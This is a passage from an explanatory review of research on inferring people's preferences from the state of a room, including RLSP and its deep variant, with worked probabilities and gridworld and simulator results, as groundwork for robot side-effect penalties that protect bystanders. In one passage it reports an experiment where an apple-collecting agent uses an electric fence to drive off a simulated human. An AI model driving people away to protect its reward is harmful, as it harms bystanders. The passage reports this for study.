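The result also depends on the prior over θ, the weight on breaking the vase. If walking through the vase and walking around it are otherwise equally good, Alice breaks it with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. The caring Alice from the earlier calculation, who breaks it on 2% of her crossings, has a θ of about −3.9. An intact vase becomes more probable as θ falls, so with no prior the estimate would fall without limit. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, a bell curve over each weight. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation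 of 1, the best estimate of θ is −0.40 after one crossing and −1.18 after five. A wider prior would give more negative estimates from the same evidence, so the designer's choice of prior partly determines how strong Alice's preference seems.

### Adding the two rewards

A robot that optimised only the inferred reward would usually stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice was acting on her preferences and ended up at s₀, so s₀ is likely to get the highest reward of any state. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred weights to the specified ones:

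θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

Here θ_spec is the reward function that Alice gave the robot, and λ sets the weight of her instructions relative to the preferences inferred from the room.

They also tried centring the Gaussian prior on θ_spec, so that RLSP would return a combined reward function directly. This looks more principled than adding the weights, but it assumes that Alice's past behaviour probably served the same reward function as her instructions. People tend to give a robot instructions because they want something to change, so the two reward functions should differ in a predictable way. The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that adding the weights was slightly more robust.

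### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds and compared it with three simpler approaches. The first optimised the specified reward with no correction. The second penalised any difference between the current features and those of s₀. The third used relative reachability, the 2018 penalty on making states harder to reach. The researchers tuned the trade-off between task and correction for every method. In the first round of tests, they gave RLSP Alice's exact starting point.

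| Environment | No correction | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
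| Far-away vase | Succeeds in reaching the door but breaks the vase | Succeeds | Succeeds | Breaks the vase |

In the room with the vase, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walked around the vase. RLSP also gave carpets a small positive weight because the likely routes to Alice's door crossed them, even though Alice had no preference for carpets.

The toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke it immediately, because the penalty covered changes in the train's location and a broken train doesn't move. RLSP put no weight on the location, which changed constantly and didn't help explain s₀, but put a negative weight on broken trains.

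The apple world has three trees and a basket, and Alice's instructions contain no reward. The basket was empty when she started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP inferred that apples in the basket are good and apples on trees are bad, and the robot harvested apples. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, because a penalty can only discourage action.

In the battery world, a train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries and has one left, and the train is running. Her instructions mention both the train and the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties treat using up a battery as a side effect, so neither robot using them keeps the train going in the hard version. The RLSP robot delivers the battery in both versions. Its inferred reward function is still partly wrong because it includes a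 dislike of batteries, which would leave the room in almost the same state as a liking for a running train.

The researchers designed each world to show one property of the algorithm, and in one world that property makes it fail. The table therefore shows which kinds of mistake each method makes, but not how often they would occur elsewhere. The worlds also suit RLSP because someone has already lived in each of them. In a gridworld without a human past, the observed state would contain no evidence for RLSP to use.

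The apple result is both good and bad for bystanders. Alice may be pleased to find her apples picked, but a stranger whose half-full basket stands under a tree hasn't asked for help and may have reasons for stopping at two apples. Shah and colleagues were themselves unsure that such active help is desirable, since the robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one it was given.

### The far-away vase

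In the last world, Alice starts in the bottom left corner. The vase is nowhere near her route, but it is directly on the robot's way to the purple door. The two penalties don't depend on where Alice walked, so the robots that use them go around the vase. The RLSP robot breaks it. If the algorithm is given Alice's starting position, the only pasts in which she could have hit the vase involve long, pointless detours. These pasts have very low probabilities and add almost nothing to the sum, so the weight on broken vases comes out near zero.

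Shah and colleagues then repeated the tests without giving RLSP Alice's starting state, so that it treated every starting state as equally likely. This time the robot avoided breaking the vase. Some of the possible pasts begin at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to Alice's goal runs through the vase. If she started there, she must have walked around it. These pasts were enough for RLSP to assign a clearly negative weight to broken vases.

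In the original room, the same uncertainty reduced the weight on broken vases, because many of the added pasts never took Alice near the vase. The crossing calculation has the same pattern. A robot that knows there were five crossings reaches 0.97 and one that knows there were none stays at 0.5, while a robot unsure which of the two happened reaches 0.65.

Making the starting state uncertain changed little in the other worlds. RLSP no longer inferred a liking for carpets, since many of the added pasts didn't involve crossing one. It also gave apples in the basket a smaller weight, because Alice might have started with one or two already there. The robot still harvested apples and delivered the battery.

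Shah and colleagues describe the failure with a known start as a kind of overfitting to the few pasts that fit the evidence. This seems right for the carpets, but another explanation fits the far-away vase better. If Alice did start in the corner, the vase's survival is no evidence about her preferences, and the algorithm was correct to learn nothing from it. The mistake came afterwards, when the robot treated a weight of zero as permission to break the vase. The robot that was uncertain about the start spared the vase because the algorithm simulated crossings that never took place. This would not have protected a vase in an alcove that no plausible route goes past. If the algorithm simulates only the user's past, a bystander's belongings may well be in such a place.

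### How long people have been there

RLSP also requires a value for T, the number of steps Alice acted for. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed T while keeping the true one fixed. They left the starting state uncertain for this test because, with a known start and the wrong T, the algorithm often detects that Alice couldn't have reached the observed state in the assumed number of steps.

When the assumed T was too short, performance fell because one or two actions could have served many different goals, so the estimate of what Alice wanted remained uncertain. When T was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care, but it became worse at learning what to do. For example, collecting only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that Alice had little interest in apples. Performance also fell in the battery world, because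 Alice would have had to wait until the 98th step to put the battery in, and no sensible reward function leads to that.

In the worst cases the robot did about as well as one that only followed its instructions, so a wrong T removed the benefit of RLSP but did no further harm. This is reassuring for gridworlds, but Shah and colleagues were cautious about extending the result beyond them. People make long plans with many stages, and an algorithm that looks back over too short a period may capture only part of a plan.

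The horizon also means that, mathematically, RLSP models Alice as though her plans ended when the robot arrived. Suppose the carpenter from the workshop has gone to lunch and left a half-glued chair in clamps on the bench. An algorithm that treats this as the end of the plan will infer that the carpenter likes clamped chairs. A penalty based on that inference would at least make the robot leave the chair alone until the glue had dried, but it might also make the robot stop the carpenter's next visitor from borrowing the clamps.

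### What RLSP has to be told

RLSP works from a single state because the designer supplies everything else the robot needs. This includes the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the world and how the world changes by itself. Without them, the robot can't tell which features of the room people created. If it doesn't know that dust settles, for example, it might conclude that the carpenter deliberately keeps the shelves dusty. The robot can't learn the dynamics from one state, so if the designer didn't supply them, it would have to learn them while it works and keep revising its inferences about the past.

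The designer must also choose the features. If the list doesn't include vases, no evidence can give them a weight. Allowing every possible feature wouldn't help, because a reward function that gives 1 to the exact state s₀ and 0 to every other state would then explain the room very well and keep the robot from touching anything. Krakovna and colleagues called RLSP promising, but objected that choosing features adds to the designer's work, which automatic penalties were supposed to reduce. Relative reachability also requires known dynamics, but no list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later used learned models instead of hand-made features.

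The preferences RLSP infers from the room also often conflict with the robot's instructions. If Alice's room is messy and she asks the robot to tidy it, RLSP will infer that she doesn't mind a mess. Adding the inferred reward function to the one for her instructions resolves the conflict using the weight λ, which doesn't depend on whether she minds. Shah and colleagues would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask her. They also suggested splitting the inferred reward function into Alice's task, such as reaching the black door, and the conditions she respected while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot could then drop her task and keep her conditions, which are what a side-effect penalty is meant to protect. The researchers had no method for making the split, but they thought comparing several people might provide one, since different people are likely to have different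 tasks and similar conditions.

Some of the things people need most take no effort to get or keep. People want the air to contain oxygen, but nobody put it there, and the air stays breathable despite what people do. RLSP would therefore find no preference for oxygen. Shah and colleagues considered this a minor issue for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

### The room as a choice

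Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpreted the observed state differently. They argued that many kinds of human behaviour amount to choosing one option from a set, even when nobody presents the set. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to let it continue. Similarly, people who leave a room in a certain state have chosen that state over the others they could have left it in, so if shoes stand in a neat row at the entrance, somebody preferred that to a heap.

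Let ψ(s) stand for all the pasts that end in state s, each with the same probability, and let r(τ) be the total reward of a past. The probability that people with reward function r leave the room in state s is then

P(s | r) = exp( α · E[r(τ)] ) / Σ exp( α · E[r(τ′)] )

E[r(τ)] is the average reward over the pasts in ψ(s), and the sum in the denominator runs over all the states that people could have chosen. As before, α is how reliably people choose well. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is almost the formula in RLSP, except for the order of operations. RLSP works out the probability of each past and then adds the probabilities, while the implicit-choice version averages the rewards of the pasts and then turns the average into a probability.

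The difference can affect what a robot infers from the dusty vase. If a person is indifferent to dust, every past has a reward of 0, so the implicit-choice formula makes a dusty vase and a clean one equally probable. If the person values dust at 1, and α = 1, the probability of a dusty vase is 0.73. A robot that initially considers these two preferences equally likely and then sees dust will raise the probability that the person likes dust to 0.59. RLSP takes into account that dust settles unless somebody removes it. If an indifferent person leaves the vase dusty 95% of the time and a person who likes dust does so 98% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.51. RLSP's version therefore seems better for things that happen by themselves, which are common in places that people share.

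The choice formula is useful because it puts very different evidence on the same scale. If two observations are independent once the reward function is fixed, the robot can multiply their probabilities. It could combine the state of a workshop with a few mornings of watching the carpenter, or with an occasion when somebody pushed the robot away. Jeon and colleagues warn that the designer may get the set of options wrong because nobody sees it, and this applies to RLSP as well. An untrodden carpet is evidence that people avoid walking on it only if they could have done so. If the door was locked until this morning, the carpet is no more evidence of a preference than the far-away vase.

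### From a reward function to a goal prior

RLSP returns one reward function, which the robot then tries to maximise along with its task. A side-effect penalty instead needs a prior over many possible goals, so that the robot can avoid putting them out of reach without pursuing any of them itself.

The likelihood p(s₀ | θ) can supply this as well. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of each set of weights is

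p(θ | s₀) ∝ p(s₀ | θ) · p(θ)

Shah and colleagues included an algorithm that draws samples from this posterior. It starts from random weights θ and proposes a small random change. It works out how Alice would behave under the new weights and how probable that behaviour makes s₀. The algorithm accepts the new weights if their posterior probability is higher, and otherwise accepts them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. The weights recorded over many rounds approximate the posterior. In early trials, this was slower and noisier than RLSP, and the researchers used only the average of the samples. They didn't develop the algorithm further, but noted that the full distribution could help a robot to act cautiously or to decide what to ask Alice.

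With N samples θ₁ to θ_N, the future-task formula becomes

β · (1/N) · Σ V_θᵢ(s)

Each sampled reward function replaces a goal g and has probability 1/N. V_θᵢ(s) should again be the affected person's own value function, so such samples could be used directly in the penalty of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues.

A robot using the 2020 penalty would behave differently in the apple world. The penalty compares the robot's results with those of doing nothing, so the robot would get no credit for filling the basket. It would lose points for knocking over a tree, because people who want apples could no longer pick them. It would also leave a stranger's apples where they were.

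Sampling from the posterior would also change what the robot does with the far-away vase. Suppose the penalty weight is 10 and a short route saves the robot 2 points. As before, θ is the value somebody places on the vase being broken, with a Gaussian prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If nobody ever passed the vase, RLSP's single best estimate of θ is 0, and a robot using that estimate breaks the vase. The posterior is the same as the prior, so half of the sampled people would mind the breakage and half would welcome it. If the penalty counts losses and ignores gains, as the comparison with doing nothing requires, the average loss is 0.40. The penalty is then 4 points, and the robot goes around.

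This figure can rise or fall with the evidence. If Alice crossed once and left the vase intact, the average loss rises to 0.61 and the penalty to 6.1 points. Suppose instead that the object is a carpet, and that Alice left a mark by walking across it when the way around was just as easy. The average loss from another mark then falls to 0.19 and the penalty to 1.9 points. The robot saves slightly more than that by taking the short route, so it can cross the carpet too.

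Keeping the whole distribution therefore restores the caution that RLSP loses when it has no evidence. But the robot will be equally cautious about everything else that people have had no reason to touch, including things nobody would miss. Signs of wear may be as useful as signs of care in such a penalty, because the robot can learn from them what it is free to use.

If the designer has a list of goals, the calculation is simpler. Suppose the workshop robot, which started with a P(bench) of 0.05, finds tools laid out on the bench. Suppose also that finding them there is ten times as probable if the carpenter wants to work at the bench as it is under any other goal. P(bench) then rises to 10/29, or about 0.34. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the robot keeps the bench clear from the first day, whereas it needed two mornings when it relied on watched behaviour alone.

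Psychologists have tested a model of this form on people. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 participants 23 pictures of small rooms, each with three possible goals, up to three doors and a pile of cookie crumbs someone had dropped. Participants judged which goal the person was heading for and, if there were several doors, which one the person had used. The model starts with equal probabilities for all doors and goals, adds up the probabilities of all the paths that could have left crumbs in that spot, and returns a probability for each door and goal. Its answers correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average judgements.

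The person with the cookie is a stranger whom the observer doesn't serve, and so is closer to a bystander than anyone in the RLSP experiments. But the researchers told participants that the person walked directly to one of the three goals, and the model used the same assumptions. The result shows that people's inferences are similar to the model's under those assumptions. It can't show that either would correctly infer the goals of real visitors, who may wander or want something that isn't in a corner of the room.

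No preprint on arXiv appears to use p(θ | s₀) as the goal prior of a side-effect penalty. Krakovna and colleagues came close in 2020, but they suggested learning the task distribution from human feedback. An experiment that used p(θ | s₀) this way would have to settle whose goals the posterior describes. A room contains evidence about the people who have used it, but no trace of a visitor who enters for the first time with the robot. For that visitor, the posterior is useful only to the extent that newcomers want what earlier occupants wanted.

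## From gridworlds to simulated robots and real rooms, from 2020

RLSP stores a probability for every state the world can be in, which is possible in a gridworld but not for a robot whose joints can take any angle. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner and colleagues avoided this limit by using neural networks. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples a few hundred plausible pasts instead of summing over all of them. Like RLSP, it infers the preferences of a single user.

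### Simulating the past backwards

Deep RLSP samples possible pasts by working back from s₀ one step at a time, alternating between two learned models. The inverse policy takes a state and estimates which action the person took just before it. The inverse dynamics model takes that state and action and estimates the previous state.

Each update of the weights θ then has three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from s₀ and add up the features along the way.
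2. Go to the earliest state of each simulated past, simulate forwards a person who acts on the current θ, and add up the features again.
3. Change θ in proportion to the backward totals minus the forward totals.

Suppose the room contains an intact vase, and the current θ describes a user who wants to break it. The backward simulation starts from s₀, so the vase is intact throughout, but in the forward simulation the user breaks it. The update therefore lowers the weight on broken vases. The weights stop changing when the two simulations match.

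This is the RLSP gradient, except that Lindner and colleagues dropped a correction for luck, which averages to zero and takes a lot of computation. The inverse policy depends on what the person wants, so the algorithm has to keep retraining it as θ changes.

The features are 30 numbers that also come from a neural network. The network learns to encode each state reached by random movements as these numbers and to reconstruct the state from them. It couldn't learn which features matter from the RLSP gradient, because a single state contains too little information.

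The designer no longer has to list vases and carpets, but the learned features describe what varies when a robot moves at random, which may not be what people care about. In the gridworlds from 2019, a door is only a location, and nothing in the data marks it as important, so Lindner and colleagues used the original hand-made features there. Deep RLSP then behaved like RLSP in all five worlds. It learned nothing significant about the far-away vase, which they considered the correct result.

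Deep RLSP also ignores where the person started. Someone leaving San Francisco airport probably took a different flight if she came from New York than if she came from Tokyo, but the inverse models don't take this into account. In return, the designer no longer needs to know how long people have been in the environment.

### Returns from a single state

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP in the physics simulator MuJoCo on bodies including a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged runner called the cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward function to stand in for the user. They then gave Deep RLSP only the simulator and one state from one of the policy's runs.

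They also tried a much simpler rule, AverageFeatures, which rewards the agent for keeping its features similar to those of s₀ and does not simulate the past. The table gives the average return, or total true reward, over three runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pendulum | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 |
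| Cheetah running forwards | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | 13,236 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | 13,361 |
| Hopper, when a fall costs reward but doesn't end the run | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 3,363 |

The pendulum scores vary widely between runs. A mean of 303 with a standard error of 299 would result from three runs if one scored about 900 and the other two about 4. Deep RLSP can apparently solve this task from one state, but not reliably.

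AverageFeatures clearly performs best when the cheetah runs backwards. The state includes the speed of every joint, so one snapshot of a running cheetah is already enough to specify the task, and an agent that keeps its features close to the snapshot's has to keep running. A good score on this task therefore isn't evidence that simulating the past helps.

The simple rule, AverageFeatures, does worse when it matters how a state came about. In the battery gridworld, s₀ contains one unused battery, and AverageFeatures learned a reward for leaving batteries unused. It also failed to reproduce a cheetah balancing on its front leg, which Deep RLSP learned fairly well from a single state. Most rooms are more like the battery gridworld than the simulated running task, because a robot that only kept a room similar to s₀ would preserve the dust as well as the vase.

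Lindner and colleagues reported several problems that would matter for a side-effect penalty. They found it hard to train good inverse models, whose errors accumulate with every step backwards. They therefore looked back at most 10 steps, and results got worse when they tried 30. Ten steps cover a brief movement of a simulated leg, whereas a carpenter may arrange a workshop over several years. The algorithm also needs a simulator of the environment. When they replaced it with a learned model, the resulting behaviour didn't carry over to the actual environment.

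The learned reward functions were also less reliable than the behaviour Deep RLSP produced while learning them. When the researchers optimised the balancing reward function more thoroughly, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. This weakness would directly affect a side-effect penalty, which needs the value function V(s) that comes from the reward function.

### A simulated human beside the agent

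Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, looked for evidence of human preferences inside an agent trained for another purpose. The agent earns reward by collecting apples in a gridworld. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The agent can scare the human away with an electric fence, but using the fence reduces its reward, so the best time to switch it on is just before the human gets angry.

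After training the agent, Wichers trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict from the agent's internal activations whether the human was content. It scored an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.80 for a classifier that used the image of the environment. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

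The human in this experiment is a bystander, since the agent doesn't serve him, and the agent uses its information about him to drive him off. When Wichers stopped reducing the agent's reward for apples lost to the human, the score from the agent's activations fell to 0.79, almost the same as the 0.78 from the image. The agent represented the human's preferences well only when he could reduce its reward. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to represent the preferences of bystanders who can't affect its reward well, and those bystanders most need a penalty to protect them.

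### Where people put things

Household robotics researchers have tested a related kind of inference on arrangements that real people made. They want a robot to predict where a user would put their things, and put them there. A side-effect penalty could use these predictions to estimate which arrangements people want to keep.

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected 432 arrangements from 72 online workers for *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one simulated place, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The researchers then removed some objects from an arrangement and tested how well several methods could put them back, usually with access to the same person's other arrangements.

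ContextSortLM, the researchers' own method, chose the person's actual location for 59% of the objects. It uses a language model to summarise the earlier arrangements as a list of acceptable places, and combines this list with the present scene. A similar method that summarises those arrangements in prose got 53%. A method that uses one earlier arrangement and ignores the present scene got 44%, and ConSOR, which uses only the present scene, got 37%. ConSOR's task is the closest to RLSP's, since both work from a single state. But ConSOR is also the only one of the four methods that doesn't use a large language model, so the lack of earlier arrangements may not explain the whole gap.

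People were often unsure of a person's preferences too. The researchers asked 108 raters which predictions matched those preferences perfectly. For cabinets with identical compartments in rows and columns, 27% answered that none did, and some of them wrote that the person's preferences were unclear. In crowded scenes, ContextSortLM sometimes grouped dissimilar objects. A single stray object, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, could also cause errors.

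The workers were less consistent than the rule-following characters in earlier datasets, and might put a jar of peanut butter on one shelf one time and on another the next. This variation matters for a goal prior, because a method that returns only the most likely place discards the alternatives. If a person uses the upper shelf 60% of the time and the counter 40%, the penalty should protect access to both.

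People also differ widely in where they put things. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 63 participants placed the same objects in a simulated kitchen and living room. For each pair of participants, the researchers divided the number of placements they shared by the total number of distinct placements the two made. The average was 0.27 overall, 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. If two people each place ten objects, a score of 0.27 means they agree on about four. A prior learned from one occupant's arrangement would therefore be a poor guide to where a visitor expects to find things, especially in a living room.

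Fashae and colleagues explained these choices by four considerations: what fits the space, what is convenient for daily routines, which objects belong together, and where most people would expect to find things. Participants who rated any of the first three highly tended to be more satisfied with their arrangements, but other people's expectations had no clear effect of their own. The researchers suggest that common sense mainly rules out bad places and leaves several good ones.

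When a planner gave the four considerations the same weights as a participant, it put 40% to 90% of the objects where that participant had put them. The researchers chose only four participants for this test, so the range doesn't show how well the planner would do for most people. The planner did worst for a participant who weighted all four considerations equally, for whom it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl.

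### When the room changes

A preference is more useful in a goal prior if it also holds in rooms where nobody has observed the person. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built a benchmark of 290 simulated preferences to test this. Their main experiments focus on preferences about where things go and how to handle them, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge, and about the order of tasks, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. A model receives three recordings of a user's behaviour and a vague instruction in a new scene, and must name the preference that applies. GPT-5.5 received written records of objects and actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video. Newer models have since replaced both.

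Changing the room lowered accuracy most for preferences about the order of tasks. Gemini named 68% of these correctly when the recordings came from the same room as the test, and 52% when they came from a different room. GPT-5.5 fell from 87% to 78%. Xu and colleagues think the models using video partly learned the background and layout instead of the user's rule. For preferences about where things go and how to handle them, Gemini and GPT-5.5 both lost only about 3 percentage points.

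The researchers also withheld the recordings, leaving a model with only the instruction and the scene. GPT-5.5 still identified 82% of the preferences about placement and handling, compared with 92% when it had the recordings. For preferences about order, the share fell from 78% to 19%. A robot meeting a bystander for the first time is in much the same position. It may be able to use general knowledge to guess where the person probably keeps the milk, but not that they always wipe the table before unpacking.

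All these preferences are synthetic, and the variety in the living-room study suggests that general knowledge may work less well with real people. The tests do support having a model state the inferred preference in words before planning. When GPT-5.5 did this, its plans needed about half as many corrections as when it planned directly from the recordings. A stated rule is also easier to turn into a goal for a penalty than a pattern of movements is.

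Most of this research assumes that the objects already in a room are in the right places. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) dropped that assumption. Its test scenes, generated by a language model, include misplaced objects and objects that the robot should not put anywhere, and existing methods had difficulty with both.

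Letting a robot leave an object alone may matter more for bystanders than for users. A visitor's bag on the kitchen table doesn't fit any pattern in how the user arranges things. A robot that had to find a place for everything would put the bag away, perhaps in a cupboard where the visitor wouldn't look.

### What people infer from crumbs and coats

People make inferences of this kind all the time, and the cookie-crumb study by Lopez-Brau and colleagues gives further evidence of how. In the first experiment, they also tested a simpler model that used only features such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal and door. Its answers correlated with people's guesses at 0.49, compared with 0.94 for the model that reconstructs paths.

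In another experiment, 160 participants also saw which goals or doors the same stranger had chosen on nine earlier visits. The model turned these visits into a prior and updated it with the position of the crumbs. Its answers correlated at 0.91 with the participants' judgements. A robot would need the same calculation to combine a learned goal prior with the observed state, and people seem to do something similar.

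Forty people were then asked to draw the path they thought the stranger had taken. The proportion of drawn paths that ended at each goal, or began at each door, correlated at 0.89 with the judgements from the first experiment. This supports the idea that people reconstruct what happened rather than just applying a rule of thumb about distances.

In their review *Traces of Our Past*, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) describe a wider range of such inferences. Even young children can look at a dresser with some drawers open and judge whether somebody was searching for something and how well that person knew where it was. People usually take order as a sign that somebody was there, but not if gravity or another natural process could have produced it. RLSP similarly uses its model of the dynamics to disregard dust.

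Some traces are deliberate messages. People may leave a coat on a chair to show that the seat is taken, or put a small object in a path to show that nobody should walk there. RLSP could easily miss such a message because it relies on states that would be unlikely unless somebody cared about them, and people leave coats on chairs for many reasons. A robot would need to know the convention. This seems worth building in, because a bystander who has never spoken to the robot can use such a signal to protect a goal.

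### Rooms that several people have shaped

Lindner and colleagues described shared environments as an unsolved problem. Their algorithm treats the observed state as the result of one person's actions, but in any realistic environment many people act at once, and each limits what the others can do. They expected that handling this would require new algorithms.

Even the number of people can be hard to infer. In their last experiment, Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed participants two piles of crumbs and asked whether one person or two had been in the room. The model's estimates correlated with the participants' answers at 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). They matched least well when the evidence only moderately favoured one answer.

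One person's tidying can remove the evidence of what another person wants. Suppose a carpenter leaves tools on the workbench on 80% of evenings when planning to use it the next morning, and on 8% of other evenings. A cleaner puts all the tools away every night. The robot arrives after the cleaner has left and finds the bench clear. It starts with P(bench) = 0.6 from earlier evidence and, as before, keeps the bench accessible only if P(bench) is above 0.2.

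If the robot assumes that only the carpenter uses the workshop, a clear bench has a probability of 0.2 if the carpenter wants the bench and 0.92 otherwise. After one night, P(bench) falls to

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.92) = 0.25

After a second night, P(bench) falls to 0.07, and the robot leaves its pallet in front of the bench. A robot whose model includes the cleaner would predict a clear bench whatever the carpenter wants, so its P(bench) would stay at 0.6 and it would keep taking the detour.

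Knowing about the cleaner prevents the false inference but doesn't restore the evidence the cleaner removed. If the cleaner missed one night in ten, tools on the bench would still be ten times as probable under the goal of using it, and finding them would raise P(bench) from 0.6 to 0.94. On the other nine nights, the robot would learn almost nothing about the carpenter. It would learn more by coming at noon, when the carpenter's tools are out.

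The cleaner might also be the robot's user. A clear bench is good evidence that somebody wants it clear, so the robot would correctly learn the user's preference from it, even though the clear bench doesn't show what the bystander prefers.

RLSP's formula can be extended to two people with weights θ_A and θ_B:

p(s₀ | θ_A, θ_B) = Σ p(τ | θ_A, θ_B), over every joint past τ that ends in s₀

The extension is easy to write down, but it doubles the number of unknown weights, and there is still only one state to infer them from. A clear bench could equally come from a carpenter who wants the bench and a cleaner who tidies it, or from a carpenter who doesn't want the bench and a cleaner who never touches it. The designer also has to specify who was there, when each person acted and how they reacted to each other.

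Recordings of both people would help. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method that infers a separate reward function for each of several interacting agents from recordings of their joint behaviour. Zhang notes that people's choices reflect their expectations about others as well as their own preferences. A carpenter who knows that the cleaner will put everything away may stop leaving tools out, and then even a recording would not show that the carpenter wants them there.

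A robot also needs to know who owns what. In *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025), agents have to find objects that belong to particular people, such as Lily's backpack, and the systems tested did much worse than humans. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, simulates two couples and a pair of roommates. In early tests, models had difficulty with requests that affected several people, so its designers added a separate set of 100 episodes on this problem. Both benchmarks mostly concern people the robot serves. Visitors would probably be harder because the robot has less information about them.

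### Power, constraint and neglect

The state of a room depends on what people could do there as well as on what they wanted. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a study of AI assistants in shared homes, one participant wanted to lock their settings so that a sister couldn't change them. Once locked, the settings are evidence of the participant's preferences but no longer of the sister's, even if she wants them changed.

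When people have unequal influence over a room, a side-effect penalty learned from the room's state can be wrong. Suppose the cleaner prefers a clear bench by 0.2, the carpenter prefers to have the tools out by 1, and the cleaner has 90% of the influence over how the room ends up. Weighted by influence, the preference for a clear bench is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the preference for tools is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so the bench is usually clear. A robot that infers a single reward function from the room will conclude that people prefer the bench clear. But putting the tools away harms the carpenter five times as much as it benefits the cleaner, and a side-effect penalty should count that loss in full, whatever influence the carpenter has. Bystanders often have little influence over a place, since many are visitors or work there for only an hour a day.

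Physical limits also affect where people put things. Participants in Fashae and colleagues' study cited their own height and the presence of toddlers as reasons for their choices. One of the profiles that Collin and Ayub simulate keeps everything on low and middle shelves, within easy reach. If a robot finds all the cups on a low shelf, their owner may like them there or may be unable to reach any higher. Moving them up would be a small annoyance in the first case but put them out of reach in the second. RLSP could represent the difference only if its model of the dynamics included what this person can reach.

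A constraint can also prevent any trace from appearing. If the workshop has a step at the entrance, wheelchair users may never have gone in, so the robot will find no sign inside that anyone needs a wide path between the machines. If it narrowed the path, it would create a second barrier, which would remain after somebody built a ramp.

Neglect is ambiguous in a different way. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. If cleaning would take him an hour, the mess shows only that a clean room is worth less to him than an hour of his time. He may still value a clean room a good deal and mind very much if a robot adds to the mess. RLSP could allow for this if the designer specified how much Bob's time is worth, but it can't infer that from the room.

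Other evidence can sometimes separate these explanations. In *Inference from social evaluation*, Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that people told only that somebody was praised or blamed can infer a good deal about what happened, including what the person did, could do and was supposed to do. In the workshop, a robot would learn more about the carpenter from a note on the cupboard asking people to stop moving the tools than from the clear bench. Such complaints are most useful when the person with little influence is free to make them.

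## Agents that take account of bystanders, from 2020

An estimate of what the carpenter wants protects the carpenter only if the robot's objective uses it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed an objective of this kind for an agent that shares a place with people it doesn't serve. In their example, a robot cooks in a student kitchen before students with their own habits use it. The robot can't instruct the students or reward them for cooperating, so it can only try to leave the kitchen in a state that suits them.

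### A distribution over value functions

The agent receives its own reward at each step, multiplied by a number α₁. When it finishes in state s, it also receives

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s)

Each V is a value function that somebody might have, and P(V) is its probability. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ = 0 and ignores its own reward if α₁ = 0.

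The future-task formula is a special case with no discounting, in which every V describes what the agent itself could do. P(V) can express more than P(g), because a value function depends on a person's abilities as well as their goal. P(V) does not specify how many people there are. Ten value functions with a probability of 0.1 each could belong to ten students or be ten guesses about one student.

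The researchers tested the objective in four kitchen scenarios, in which the next cook is a bystander. For comparison, they used an agent that imagines doing the next cook's task itself. In one scenario, cooking contaminates the kitchen and the next cook has an allergy. The comparison agent spent one step cleaning, which would have been enough for its own use, but the allergic cook still couldn't use the kitchen. The considerate agent spent two steps disinfecting it, and the next cook lost no time. In another scenario, the comparison agent, which is tall, put the salt on the top shelf, and a shorter cook needed an extra step to get it. The considerate agent left the salt where the shorter cook could reach it easily. When both cooks had the same abilities, the two agents behaved identically.

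In the fourth scenario, both agents preheated the oven for someone who wanted to bake, which saved that person two steps. The sum rewards help as well as discouraging harm. A second version of the objective penalises only losses:

Σ P(V) · min( V(s), V(s₀) )

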